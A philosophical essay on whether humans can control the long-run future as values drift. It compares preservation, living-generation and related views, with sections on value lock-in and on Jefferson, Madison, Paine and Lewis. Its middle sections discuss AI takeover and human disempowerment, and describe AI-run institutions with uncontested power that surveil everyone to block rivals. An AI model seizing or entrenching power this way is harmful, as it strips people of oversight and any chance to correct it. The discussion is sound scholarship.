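# Human control over the long-run future when human values change

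## What it could mean for humans to control the future for centuries

Human control over the long-run future is the ability of some person or group to make the state of the world centuries from now depend on what they want. The idea comes up mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, where researchers, companies and governments warn that humanity could "lose control" of its future. They usually assume, without saying so, that the humans in charge a few centuries from now, if humans are still in charge, will want roughly what people want today. Without that assumption, it matters whose wants count, and a claim about "human control" could mean several different things.

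There are four competing views of what it means for humans to control the future when their values change. On the preservation view, present people control the future only if their current values shape it. On the living-generation view, humans control the future if the people alive at each time decide for themselves, whatever they then value. On the endorsed-change view, control survives a change of values if the change comes about by a process that the earlier people would accept on reflection. On the sceptical view, no generation has ever controlled the long-run future, so talk of "losing" control misdescribes the danger. All four views concern whether an arrangement counts as control, which is easy to confuse with whether its results are good.

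### Control, and the death of the controller

A thermostat is one of the simplest cases of control. Someone wants an office at 20°C, a sensor registers that the room has dropped to 17°C, and the heating runs until the room is back at 20°C. This involves a goal, a way to detect departures from it, and a way to correct them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that being in control means being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. It adds two conditions that matter a good deal over long periods. The first is that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to come up, and a founder who wanted something that would have happened anyway has not controlled the future. The second is that the means must match the disturbances. A thermostat that takes one reading a year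 can't control a building's temperature, nor can a boiler too weak for a blizzard. Similarly, an institution that copes with everything in its first decade may meet something in its third century for which it has no response.

Chin and colleagues also separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that attains it. In the office, a person sets the dial and the boiler heats the room. Suppose that person dies, and the next tenant likes 25°C and turns the dial up. The sensor and the boiler work as before, so the temperature is still under control, but no longer under the first tenant's control. If the first tenant had sealed the dial in a locked box, the room would have stayed at 20°C. She would have kept a kind of control after her death, and the living occupant would have had none. Both arrangements are "human control of the temperature" in some sense, but they exclude each other, and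 studying the boiler can't show which of them deserves the name.

The general account has the same difficulty. Chin and colleagues hold that being in control includes being able to re-set one's goals, since nobody sets all their goals at birth and people need to be able to drop the ones they no longer want. They also list goal drift, in which goals that were once aligned diverge over time, among the ways of losing control. These claims don't conflict for one person over one afternoon, but when a society's later generations want something else three centuries on, the same change can be a healthy re-setting of goals or a loss of control through drift. The answer depends on whether the society counts as one entity throughout.

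### Who controls, what they control, and for how long

Chin and colleagues maintain that control is always relative to who has it. For the long-run future there are at least three candidates: particular people alive now, the people alive at each time, and humanity as one continuing body. The field of mathematics is comparable to the third. Chin and colleagues count it as an entity with the goal of discovering mathematical truths, even though nobody set that goal and nobody could list all the field's members. Observers infer the goal from what mathematicians do. The field still pursues it although every mathematician of 1700 is dead, so perhaps humanity can steer its future in the same way.

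The comparison works, though, because mathematicians have kept the same goal. If each generation had wanted something different, it would be hard to say what mathematicians as a whole wanted between 1700 and today, or what it would mean for them to get it. The same problem arises for humanity if its values change over time.

All three candidates concern collective control, the kind that a society or humanity exercises as a whole. They have little to do with people's control over their own lives, since a woman can run her household exactly as she likes even if nobody controls the direction of her civilisation.

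People might control outcomes, such as whether a certain religion survives or whether anyone ever builds a certain weapon. They might control the decision process, for example by having people settle large matters by vote, whatever the result. Or they might control the range of options that later people still have, including the option of going back. These kinds of control conflict, because the surest way to secure an outcome is to remove the options that threaten it.

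Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. It says little about how likely anyone is to build them. Its examples of what such an institution might preserve include outcomes, such as reverence for a particular religion or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and a process, the rule that future decisions be democratic. Forethought also describes institutions that would be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Knowing that something is permanent is therefore not enough to know what later people may decide. The same applies to "value lock-in", an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt values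 from outside a much narrower set than before.

Describing how long humans control the future requires specifying both how far ahead their control reaches and how long a loss of control must last before it counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict standard for the second. Humans might stay numerous and prosperous and still lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, but this is permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic means of regaining that influence. Temporary delegation and finite interruptions do not qualify.

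That seems right for a study of existential risk, where what matters is humanity's whole future. It is odd as a general test of control. Two hundred years in which nobody living could change anything would pass as an interruption, provided that somebody could restore human influence afterwards. If "humanity" means the continuing body, fair enough. If it means the people alive at each time, then eight or so generations never had control at all, and the recovery came too late for them. So the answer to "how long" depends on the answer to "who". (There are also writers who reject the whole framing because, as Chin and colleagues report, they think humanity never had control to lose.)

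### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical account of human control over machines comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners had agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that a person is responsible for an act when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails to respond to reasons, while someone brainwashed may respond to them, but through a mechanism that is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into necessary conditions for meaningful human control over a system, which they call tracking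 and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so it depends on what the system would do in other cases. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates this. It did well only because it was tracking snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Its good record hid this, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a system that happens to do what people want is under their control only if it would have behaved differently had their reasons been different.

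Tracing requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to an indoctrinated person, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to her own.

Although this account was written with battlefields and self-driving cars in mind, two features make it useful for the long-run question. It does not require the controller to be close by in space or time. It also distinguishes control from goodness. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, which is why people can blame him.

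Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not specify whose reasons the system must track. The only explicit constraint is that the reasons be human, so those of designers, legislators and operators all qualify. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls it a primary challenge to work out whose reasons count, which of those reasons count, and what to do when they conflict. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger wants to be home for the football and would not mind if the car ran a stop sign, which traffic laws forbid. Everyone with a stake in that case is alive, and a legislature can settle the matter.

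Two questions like those about the wolves and huskies apply to an institution founded today and still running in 300 years. Would it behave differently if its founders had wanted something else? Would it behave differently if the people then alive wanted something else? The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. While the living want what the founders wanted, the institution behaves the same whichever group it tracks, just as the classifier looked fine while the wolves stood in snow. The difference shows only once values change. Since founders and descendants are both human, tracking alone gives no way to choose between them.

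Tracing helps a little, because it seems to require a living person who understands the system. Taken literally, it requires only one suitable person in the design history, who could be dead. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want there always to be people along the chain who are able and motivated to step in before something goes wrong, and those people must be alive. Tracing does not specify whom they should serve, so a caretaker could understand a system perfectly and still run it for people who died two centuries ago.

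Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the considerations that move people to act (motivating reasons) from the facts that count in favour of acting (normative reasons), and argues that control requires a system to track normative reasons. He gives the example of manipulated people, who act on their beliefs and desires but are not in control because manipulation has made those beliefs and desires unreliable. If normative reasons were the same for everybody at all times, then whenever generations disagreed about them, at least one would be mistaken, and a system would still have a single set of reasons to track.

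Veluwenkamp himself recognizes the drawback of this. If a reason applies to everyone, a system that follows it is not following anyone in particular, and tracking can no longer show who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. If reasons do differ from person to person, we again have to ask whose reasons the system should track, so in neither case does tracking single out a particular generation.

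### Value drift

Value drift is change over time in what people ultimately care about, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement. As examples, the essayist Tomasik writes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality, and that the early Christians would probably consider many liberal churches heretical. He counts marriage vows and corporate bylaws among people's attempts to keep their goals from changing.

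Human values can drift in three ways. Culture changes values when people adopt new values from the people around them, and when younger generations with different values replace older ones. Enhancement through drugs, genetic selection or other interventions would change values by altering people's bodies or brains, and so the dispositions that underlie their values. AI changes values when the systems that people consult, or that choose what they read and watch, alter what people want, whether or not anyone intended it.

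Many changes in behaviour are not value drift. Veluwenkamp's character Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If she learns that the forecast was wrong, she leaves it at home because her belief has changed, though she still dislikes getting wet. Changed circumstances can also change behaviour. Japan, then quite isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a time, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought presumes that the government feared conflict with well-armed outsiders. A government that wanted security throughout would have done the same. Tomasik quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which ultimate values do change: an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them, although it has learned nothing new about books and its surroundings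 are the same.

As a rough test, people's ultimate values have not changed if they would make their old choices again given their old beliefs and circumstances. Real cases are rarely as clear as the arsonist's, and some of Tomasik's examples look mixed. A peasant's descendants may stay away from church because they care less about obeying God, which is drift, or because they no longer believe God exists, which may not be drift.

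### Four test futures

We can compare the views by applying them to four imagined futures, each set about 300 years from now. In all of them, humans are numerous and comfortable, and the AI systems do what people instructed them to do.

In Future 1, people alive today write a charter for how the world should be and have AI-run institutions enforce it. The institutions do so faithfully for three centuries, and later humans cannot amend the charter, whatever they come to want.

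In Future 2, each generation governs itself and may undo anything earlier generations set up. Nobody forces or tricks anyone into new values. After 300 years, people's values have little in common with ours.

In Future 3, people vote, the votes are honest, and AI systems carry out the results. The same systems have spent generations advising, teaching and entertaining the voters, which has shaped what the voters want.

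In Future 4, parents choose their children's dispositions before birth, such as how trusting, ambitious or devout a child will tend to be. The children grow up, learn what their parents did, and approve of the choice. They then choose for their own children.

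## The view that control requires preserving present values

The case for the preservation view starts from the idea that controlling an outcome means making it match one's aims, so that different aims would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a couple plant an orchard for their descendants, and eighty years later a great-grandson who dislikes farming digs up the trees and builds a go-kart track. A human decided what happened to the land, but the couple did not control it, because what they wanted made no difference to the result. By the same reasoning, if the people alive in 300 years steer by aims that we do not share, we do not control the future, even though they may well do so.

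Defenders of the view can also appeal to consistency. People who fear an AI takeover usually fear the AI systems' aims. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discusses a challenge from the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why they don't also fear future humans, whose values will by default differ from ours too. Preservationists answer that human descendants with alien aims would also deprive us of control over the future, though one could instead respond to the challenge by worrying less about AI.

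### How close the match must be

A great-grandson who shared most of the couple's aims might have kept most of the orchard, so perhaps later people need only share our values roughly. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls value "fragile" and thinks that even a small difference in values could lose almost everything. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he wrote that unless the future inherits human morals in detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". Each of his examples removes one thing that humans care about. Beings who never got bored might replay a single excellent experience for ever. Beings indifferent to contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that simulate friendship and discovery.

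As stated, this claim is about how good the future would be, not who controls it. But the mechanism behind it, by which a small difference in aims leads to a large difference in results, does bear on control. Carlsmith finds the closest thing to a formal argument for this mechanism in "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

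Let U be how well a state of the world satisfies our values, and U′ how well it satisfies slightly different ones. Among the options that people ordinarily face, U and U′ go together, so someone who picks options high in U′ will mostly pick options high in U. A very powerful agent searches a far larger set, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. If the correlation breaks down out there, learning that a state has the highest possible U′ tells us nothing about its U. Our best guess at its U is then the average over the whole set:

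E[U | U′ is at its maximum] ≈ E[U]

And a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing to us.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith also quotes, compares human moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Passengers can take either the Red Line or the Green Line between Balboa Park and West Oakland. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but following their principles to the limit would lead to very different worlds.

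Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive. It needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down, and he notes the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of slight difference. Some values also take few resources to satisfy. A person who wants one particular forest left standing can get her wish even if her successors use everything else for their own ends. Above all, the argument assumes that somebody optimises the world extremely hard. It therefore supports the preservation view most where one agent or group has enormous power to reshape the world, and much less where nobody optimises that hard.

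### Binding later people

Someone who expects values to change, but wants present values to keep determining what happens, has to limit what later people can do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who does this to himself. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes and criticises the case. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he explains, and he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he does ask for her consent, and she refuses.

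Parfit approves of the wife. He thinks a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections of varying strength, such as memories and traits of character. When these connections become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, who no longer exists to release her from it, much as nobody can release her from a promise to the dead.

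Beck objects that Parfit also thinks nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man signed away someone else's inheritance. Beck adds that about twenty years will have changed the wife too, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her.

These objections concern what the young man was entitled to do and what his wife owed to whom, but they do not show that he failed to control the estate. If the peasants get the land because he wanted them to have it, despite the protests of the man he became, his plan worked. On the preservation view, he kept control of the estate by preventing his later self from deciding what happened to it.

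Political theorists have made a similar argument about whole peoples. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes the view, held by many writers, that a people uses a constitution to bind itself against its own predictable mistakes. The standard comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster once relied on this comparison but later decided that he had taken it too seriously. He changed his mind partly because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. According to *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, scholars now widely accept that the comparison fails. One reason is that a people needs some rule for making collective decisions before it can have a will, so there is no earlier "people" that could have bound itself.

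Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, asks whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to enlarge their own freedom of action. A charter meant to last three centuries would bind only other people for most of its life, because its founders would be dead. Preservationists can accept this, since founders who bind their descendants may still control what happens, even though they are not restraining themselves.

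### How AI could make preservation feasible

The Russian's plan depended on his wife, who might have died, relented or lost her own ideals. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence would let people build enforcers without these weaknesses.

The founders would begin by storing their values in whole minds instead of texts, which preserve too little. Nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by later technologies, because they did not record enough of their views. Later generations could ask the founders' whole-brain emulations, which are computer models that think as particular human brains did. If emulation were not available, the founders could discuss difficult cases at length with a specially designed AI, which would also use a great deal of data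 about them to predict their answers.

Digital error correction would then keep the stored minds intact. For example, each bit might have a 1 in 100 chance of flipping between one check and the next. If a computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value at each check, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The risk shrinks exponentially as copies are added, while the storage needed grows only in proportion to their number. Computation can use the same method, and the computing resources needed for w reliable operations grow roughly as w log w, which is manageable even for very large w. This all assumes that errors occur independently. A meteorite would destroy every copy in the building, so the institution would also need copies in many other places.

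A perfectly stored mind's values could still change once it was switched on, because acting in the world requires learning, which might alter them. In humans, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experience can disturb them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting AI systems to guard against this. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. AI systems doing routine work would frequently return to a tested state. Those whose work depended on long experience would answer to supervisors with less experience, whose values would have had less chance to change. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this approach to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the American constitution means, instead of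 leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Majority votes among copies would correct for drift that is effectively random. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds would judge the same case independently, and the majority would outvote the occasional copy that had drifted. But voting would not help if an argument moved every copy in the same direction.

Finally, the institution would need to survive its enemies and natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine one with uncontested military and economic power, whose loyal AI workers do every essential job. It would not need human soldiers, who could mutiny. It would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space. If an asteroid or a volcano darkened the sky for years, the institution could run on nuclear or stored energy. The main exceptions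 they allow are alien civilisations, which might be stronger, and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

MacAskill describes another route, in which the people in power never die. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copying probably matters more than the long life, because most dictators seem to be in more danger from their colleagues than from old age. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicated that ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years.

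Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about storing information and fending off threats, and less confident about giving AI systems the intended values and preserving those values. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. Their claim that stability could last at least millions of years is safest for a civilisation on Earth, which could achieve it by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years.

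They leave open whether anyone would build such an institution, and allow that perhaps hardly any humans would create one they could not change if they later changed their minds. But the preservation view requires that it be feasible to make values last. If it were not, then on this view present people could not control the distant future at all, and the view would lead to the same practical conclusion as the sceptical one.

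### Lock-in without a lock

Many writers call the result of such a project "lock-in". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are roughly those that an observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. In global value lock-in, the locked-in feature is the values of powerful actors.

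They considered an alternative definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, under which lock-in happens when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. That requires deciding who has the ability to change things, which is awkward when the beings in charge were designed not to want certain changes. Their own definition avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that it treats a rash decision to fix one's current best guess the same as the settled opinion of a society that has thought hard, remains open to argument, and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

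The definition also does not require anyone to be in control. Human extinction counts as lock-in even if it is an accident that nobody wanted. On the preservation view, present people control the future only if their own values last as a result of their actions.

In August 2025 MacAskill criticised the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas in some of the most important cases the people in power could change society but will not. Defining lock-in as mere persistence would also miss a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or one whose institutions kept changing but whose whole later history depended on whether America or China prevailed. MacAskill thinks that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have the best available definition, but that it makes lock-in just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no threshold at which it begins. He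 prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

Values could be locked in gradually, before anyone has the means to preserve them indefinitely. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure its power for another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach.

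He also puts a number on how much is at stake, estimating that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. To see what this means, let V be the value of the whole future and C the course of events up to 2100. The variance of V, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, splits into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first part is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100, which MacAskill estimates at about two thirds of the total. This century's events will settle the other third. He attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as AI-run institutions and concentrated power. The estimate is his own judgement, not the result of a calculation. It includes whatever gets settled, intentionally or not, so an accidental war could contribute as much as a successful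 charter.

### Whose values, exactly?

The fragility argument may prove too much. Carlsmith points out that if slightly different values lead to worthless futures under extreme optimisation, other humans are a danger as well as AI systems, because their values differ too. Some of his friends would be happy with experience machines or with endless repetition of the best experiences, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value. Utilitarians who agree on maximising pleasure might split over what the best pleasure is. So a person who accepts the argument should trust only herself. But she too will change, after reading a book or falling in love, so she should trust only herself as she is right now, and that self will not last.

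Carlsmith is writing about whom to trust with power, but the same steps apply to control. If a future steered by our descendants' aims is not under our control, then a future steered by a neighbour's aims is not under mine, and, as the Russian's case shows, neither is one steered by my own later self if my values change. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ordinary population growth would also count as a threat, since it adds people whose values differ from one's own.

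Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks that many humans would do far better with the universe than the argument suggests, and that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent as its dictator. Ordinary societies rely partly on shared norms and partly on a balance of power, so people don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power. Preservationists can draw on this idea, since present people might agree on a compromise that each finds close enough to their own values. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20°C still controls the temperature if the room varies between 19°C and 21°C.

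I find this enough to stop the regress, though it weakens the view.

If small differences between later values and ours don't matter, control is a matter of degree, and someone has to specify how far later values can differ from ours before we have lost control. A balance of power may protect everyone from the worst outcomes without giving anyone control of the result.

### Situations the founders never imagined

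Suppose a charter gives every person one vote, and in 2250 a woman makes 10,000 digital copies of her mind, each of which asks for a ballot. The founders never thought about this case. Their text doesn't clearly settle whether the copies can vote, and perhaps their values don't either.

The obvious reply is to ask the founders' stored minds. They would first need to hear about two centuries of events, however, and the briefing might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what would then count as drift and what would count as reacting properly to new information. They suggest three grounds for suspecting drift:

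- The better-informed mind wants something that plainly contradicts what the original said.
- The original, on hearing a fair summary of the new opinion, is confident that it breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that the minds themselves think should be irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

The institution could have less-informed copies question the better-informed ones, or brief many copies in different ways and let them debate. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe but imperfect option and steer its AI systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or stop technological and social change so that new situations never arose.

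The dependence on order is the most serious problem for the preservation view. If copies of the same founder reach opposite conclusions because one heard about the drawbacks first and another about the benefits, the founder's values may contain no answer for the institution to follow. In that case, the founders do not control what it does about the 10,000 ballots. Freezing the world would avoid such cases only because it would leave the founders less to control.

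Preservationists do better to concede that the founders would leave some questions open. No controller provides for everything, and the founders could still determine whether people vote, even if they didn't settle who counts as a person. The gaps would probably widen as the world moved further from the one the founders knew. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge another limit. If everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics reaches much the same conclusions, only institutions that refuse some of that thinking could preserve many different sets of values.

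### When machines enforce the charter

A more direct complaint, which C. S. Lewis anticipated in the 1940s, is that preserving our control takes control away from everyone who comes after us. If machines enforce the charter and nobody can amend it, later humans have no control over anything it covers.

Preservationists can accept this. In their view, the founders exercise control by choosing the values and preventing later changes to them, and the machines only carry out that choice.

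But the founders are also dead, and a controller is supposed to be able to change her goals as well as attain them. Suppose instead that they live on, as MacAskill imagines, able to revise the charter but content to leave it alone. In the two-hundredth year they change their minds and revise it. The same people are in charge, and they are getting what they want. Yet on the preservation view, today's people have just lost control of the future, because the values they hold today no longer shape it. Parfit's Russian would agree. Many others will take this as a sign that the view wrongly ties control to values rather than to people.

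A milder reply is that a charter need not cover everything. It might permanently ban certain weapons but let the people alive at the time decide about taxes, schools and marriage, which would give them a great deal of control. This answers the complaint only for the matters the charter leaves to them, and on those matters present values no longer determine what happens.

### Verdicts on the four futures

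On this view, Future 1, with its unamendable charter, is the clearest case of control. The people in control are the founders, whose values went into the charter. They may be a small part of everyone alive today, and they control only the questions that their values answer. If later humans want to amend the charter, the founders' control becomes easier to see, because the institutions keep doing what the founders wanted even though living people want something else.

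In Future 2, where each generation governs itself, present people have lost control, even though nobody forced or tricked anyone. If values had happened to stay the same for 300 years, present people would not have been in control either, unless their actions had kept those values from changing.

On this view, the verdict on Future 3 is the same if the voters' values have moved away from ours, and it does not depend on the AI systems' influence. If people today had instead told the systems to keep every generation attached to present values, and this had worked, the verdict would be reversed. Moulding the voters for generations would then count as a way for present people to stay in control.

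In Future 4, today's parents have some control over what their own children are like. But choosing a child's disposition does not settle her values. A child designed to be devout may devote herself to something her parents detest, and she will make her own choices for her children. Unless each generation copies the choices of the one before, present people's control fades over time, even if the children approve of what their parents did.

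## The view that control belongs to whoever is alive

On the living-generation view, control belongs to people, not to a set of values. It is a relation between people and the circumstances they live in. The great-grandson who dug up the orchard had to live with that land, while the couple who planted it were dead. Humans controlled the land because he could decide what happened to it. Similarly, humans control their future if each generation can decide for itself and can undo what earlier generations decided.

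This view fits the idea that being in control includes being able to drop goals one no longer wants. It also avoids the odd result that immortal founders lose control when they change their minds and revise their own charter. And it handles surprises well, because living people can keep learning, while a charter fixed today would still be based on today's information in 300 years.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

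In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked in a letter to James Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another. He was writing from France, where revolutionaries were drafting a constitution. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and take its fruits without using it up.

Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land goes back to society, which may pass it to his children or his creditors. They receive it under society's laws and not by natural right, so he had no natural right to burden it with debts that outlast him. If he had, he could spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks a generation has no more rights than its members do, so it can't leave such debts to the next one either. A society can make an heir pay his father's debts, but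 Jefferson compares successive generations to two independent nations, because no authority over both can make the second pay the first's debts.

To work out how long a generation's commitments should last, Jefferson first imagines people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts lasting 34 years, at 22 debts lasting 33, and at 54 debts lasting only one. Real generations overlap, so he proposes that a commitment should lapse once most of the adults who were alive at its start have died. To estimate when that happens, he uses the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, and supposes a society with that many births every year and the same pattern of deaths. It would always have 617,703 members, including 348,417 over 21, and 10,675 people would reach that age each year. Half the adults alive at any moment would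 be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years.

The number of adults in this society is constant, so new adults exactly replace those who die. After 18 years and 8 months, half the adults are people who were too young to have a say in the law, or not yet born, when it was passed. Longer lives would lengthen the term, and if the founders never died, their laws could stand forever under Jefferson's rule.

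Jefferson applies the rule to debts first. He imagines that an earlier generation of the French had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest due for 19 years and 12.5 per cent a year due for ever after that. He argues that the living would owe nothing. He says that constitutions and laws also expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Jefferson believed that nobody had raised the question before, but the historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds much of the letter commonplace for its time.

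Most of this concerns what a generation has a right to do, not whether it is in control. A people burdened by an unjust debt may have lost control even if the debt is void in principle. But Jefferson does address control when he argues that the power to repeal a law leaves the living less free than an expiry date would. The majority cannot always get its way, he says, because the people cannot all assemble, representation is unequal, factions capture the legislature, and bribery corrupts it. So a right to undo past decisions gives the living control only if they can use it.

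### Madison's reply, and Paine's

Madison answered Jefferson in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution under constant revision would lose the respect that comes with age and would breed factions. If people failed to renew it in time, the country might have no government at all. He thought that letting ordinary laws expire would also cause problems, because most property rights depend on them. As each expiry date approached, property would lose value, and those who wanted to keep the old arrangements would fight those who wanted new ones.

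These practical objections also affect control, because people need courts, records and officials to carry out what they decide. An expiry date guarantees that each generation can decide, but it may leave them without the means to act on their decision.

Madison also disagreed in principle. If nature gave the earth to the living, he argued, it gave them only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who benefit from the improvements are obliged to carry out the wishes that the dead attached to them. Some debts also benefit later people, such as those taken on to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. He thought the United States' debt might mainly benefit posterity, and that 19 years might be too short to pay it off. His condition was that the living should not owe more than they had received from the dead.

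Madison's last objection concerns consent. Jefferson assumes that a majority can bind everyone else for 19 years. Madison thinks this power rests on an agreement that must at first have been unanimous, but people who have since come of age never took part in it. Unless their silence counts as agreement, society would need their express consent, or a new unanimous vote on every law, whenever new members reached adulthood. He therefore accepts the doctrine of tacit assent, which holds that people consent to established laws they do not openly reject. He still admires Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on a generation that might burden its successors unjustly.

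The weakness of tacit assent is that people may be silent because they have no way to object. Thomas Paine dealt with this problem in *The Rights of Man* (1791), an attack on Edmund Burke, who had cited declarations in which the English Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine mocked the "vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave", but he agreed with Madison that an old law can rest on the consent of the living, because they could repeal it and have not done so. That reasoning doesn't extend to a law declared to be beyond repeal, since the living are given no way to refuse it. On this account, silence counts as assent only where people could have objected effectively, and Jefferson's list of obstacles is a fair guide to when they couldn't.

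Paine also observed that what one age thinks right, another may think wrong, and he asked whether the living or the dead should then decide. He denied that any Parliament had the right or the power to bind posterity to the end of time. Whether it has the power depends on who enforces its decisions. The Parliament of 1688 had to rely on later people to carry out its wishes, whereas the founders in Future 1 have AI-run institutions that will carry out theirs whatever later people want.

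### Making people who will want the right things

The power to repeal does not help later people, however, if an earlier generation has already settled what they will want. C. S. Lewis made this argument in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), starting from the phrase "Man's conquest of Nature". A man who buys a seat on an aeroplane has no power over nature, because the owners can refuse to carry him and his enemies can bomb him from their own. The wireless lets some people aim propaganda at others. Lewis concludes that power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception used for selective breeding extends this power to future generations, because the living decide what later people will be like and later people have no say.

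Lewis then considers the human race from its origin to its extinction. Each generation has some power over its successors and limits the power of its predecessors by altering what it inherits and rebelling against tradition. He imagines that one age, perhaps the hundredth century, uses eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleases. If that age has also thrown off tradition, the past has little hold on it, and everyone born later is subject to it. Later generations may have wonderful machines, but the dominant age has determined how they will use them, and the last humans would have the least power. Even within the dominant age, a few hundred people might hold the power.

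Earlier planners lacked the means to do this. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis is grateful to the real mothers, nurses and children who ignored such schemes. He says he is not yet asking whether the result would be good or bad. His further claim, that the planners would have no moral standard left to guide them, concerns how they would use their power. His argument is a problem for the living-generation view because people born after the hundredth century might hold free elections and repeal any law they disliked. They could meet every condition that Jefferson and Paine set, and Lewis would still say that the dominant age ruled them.

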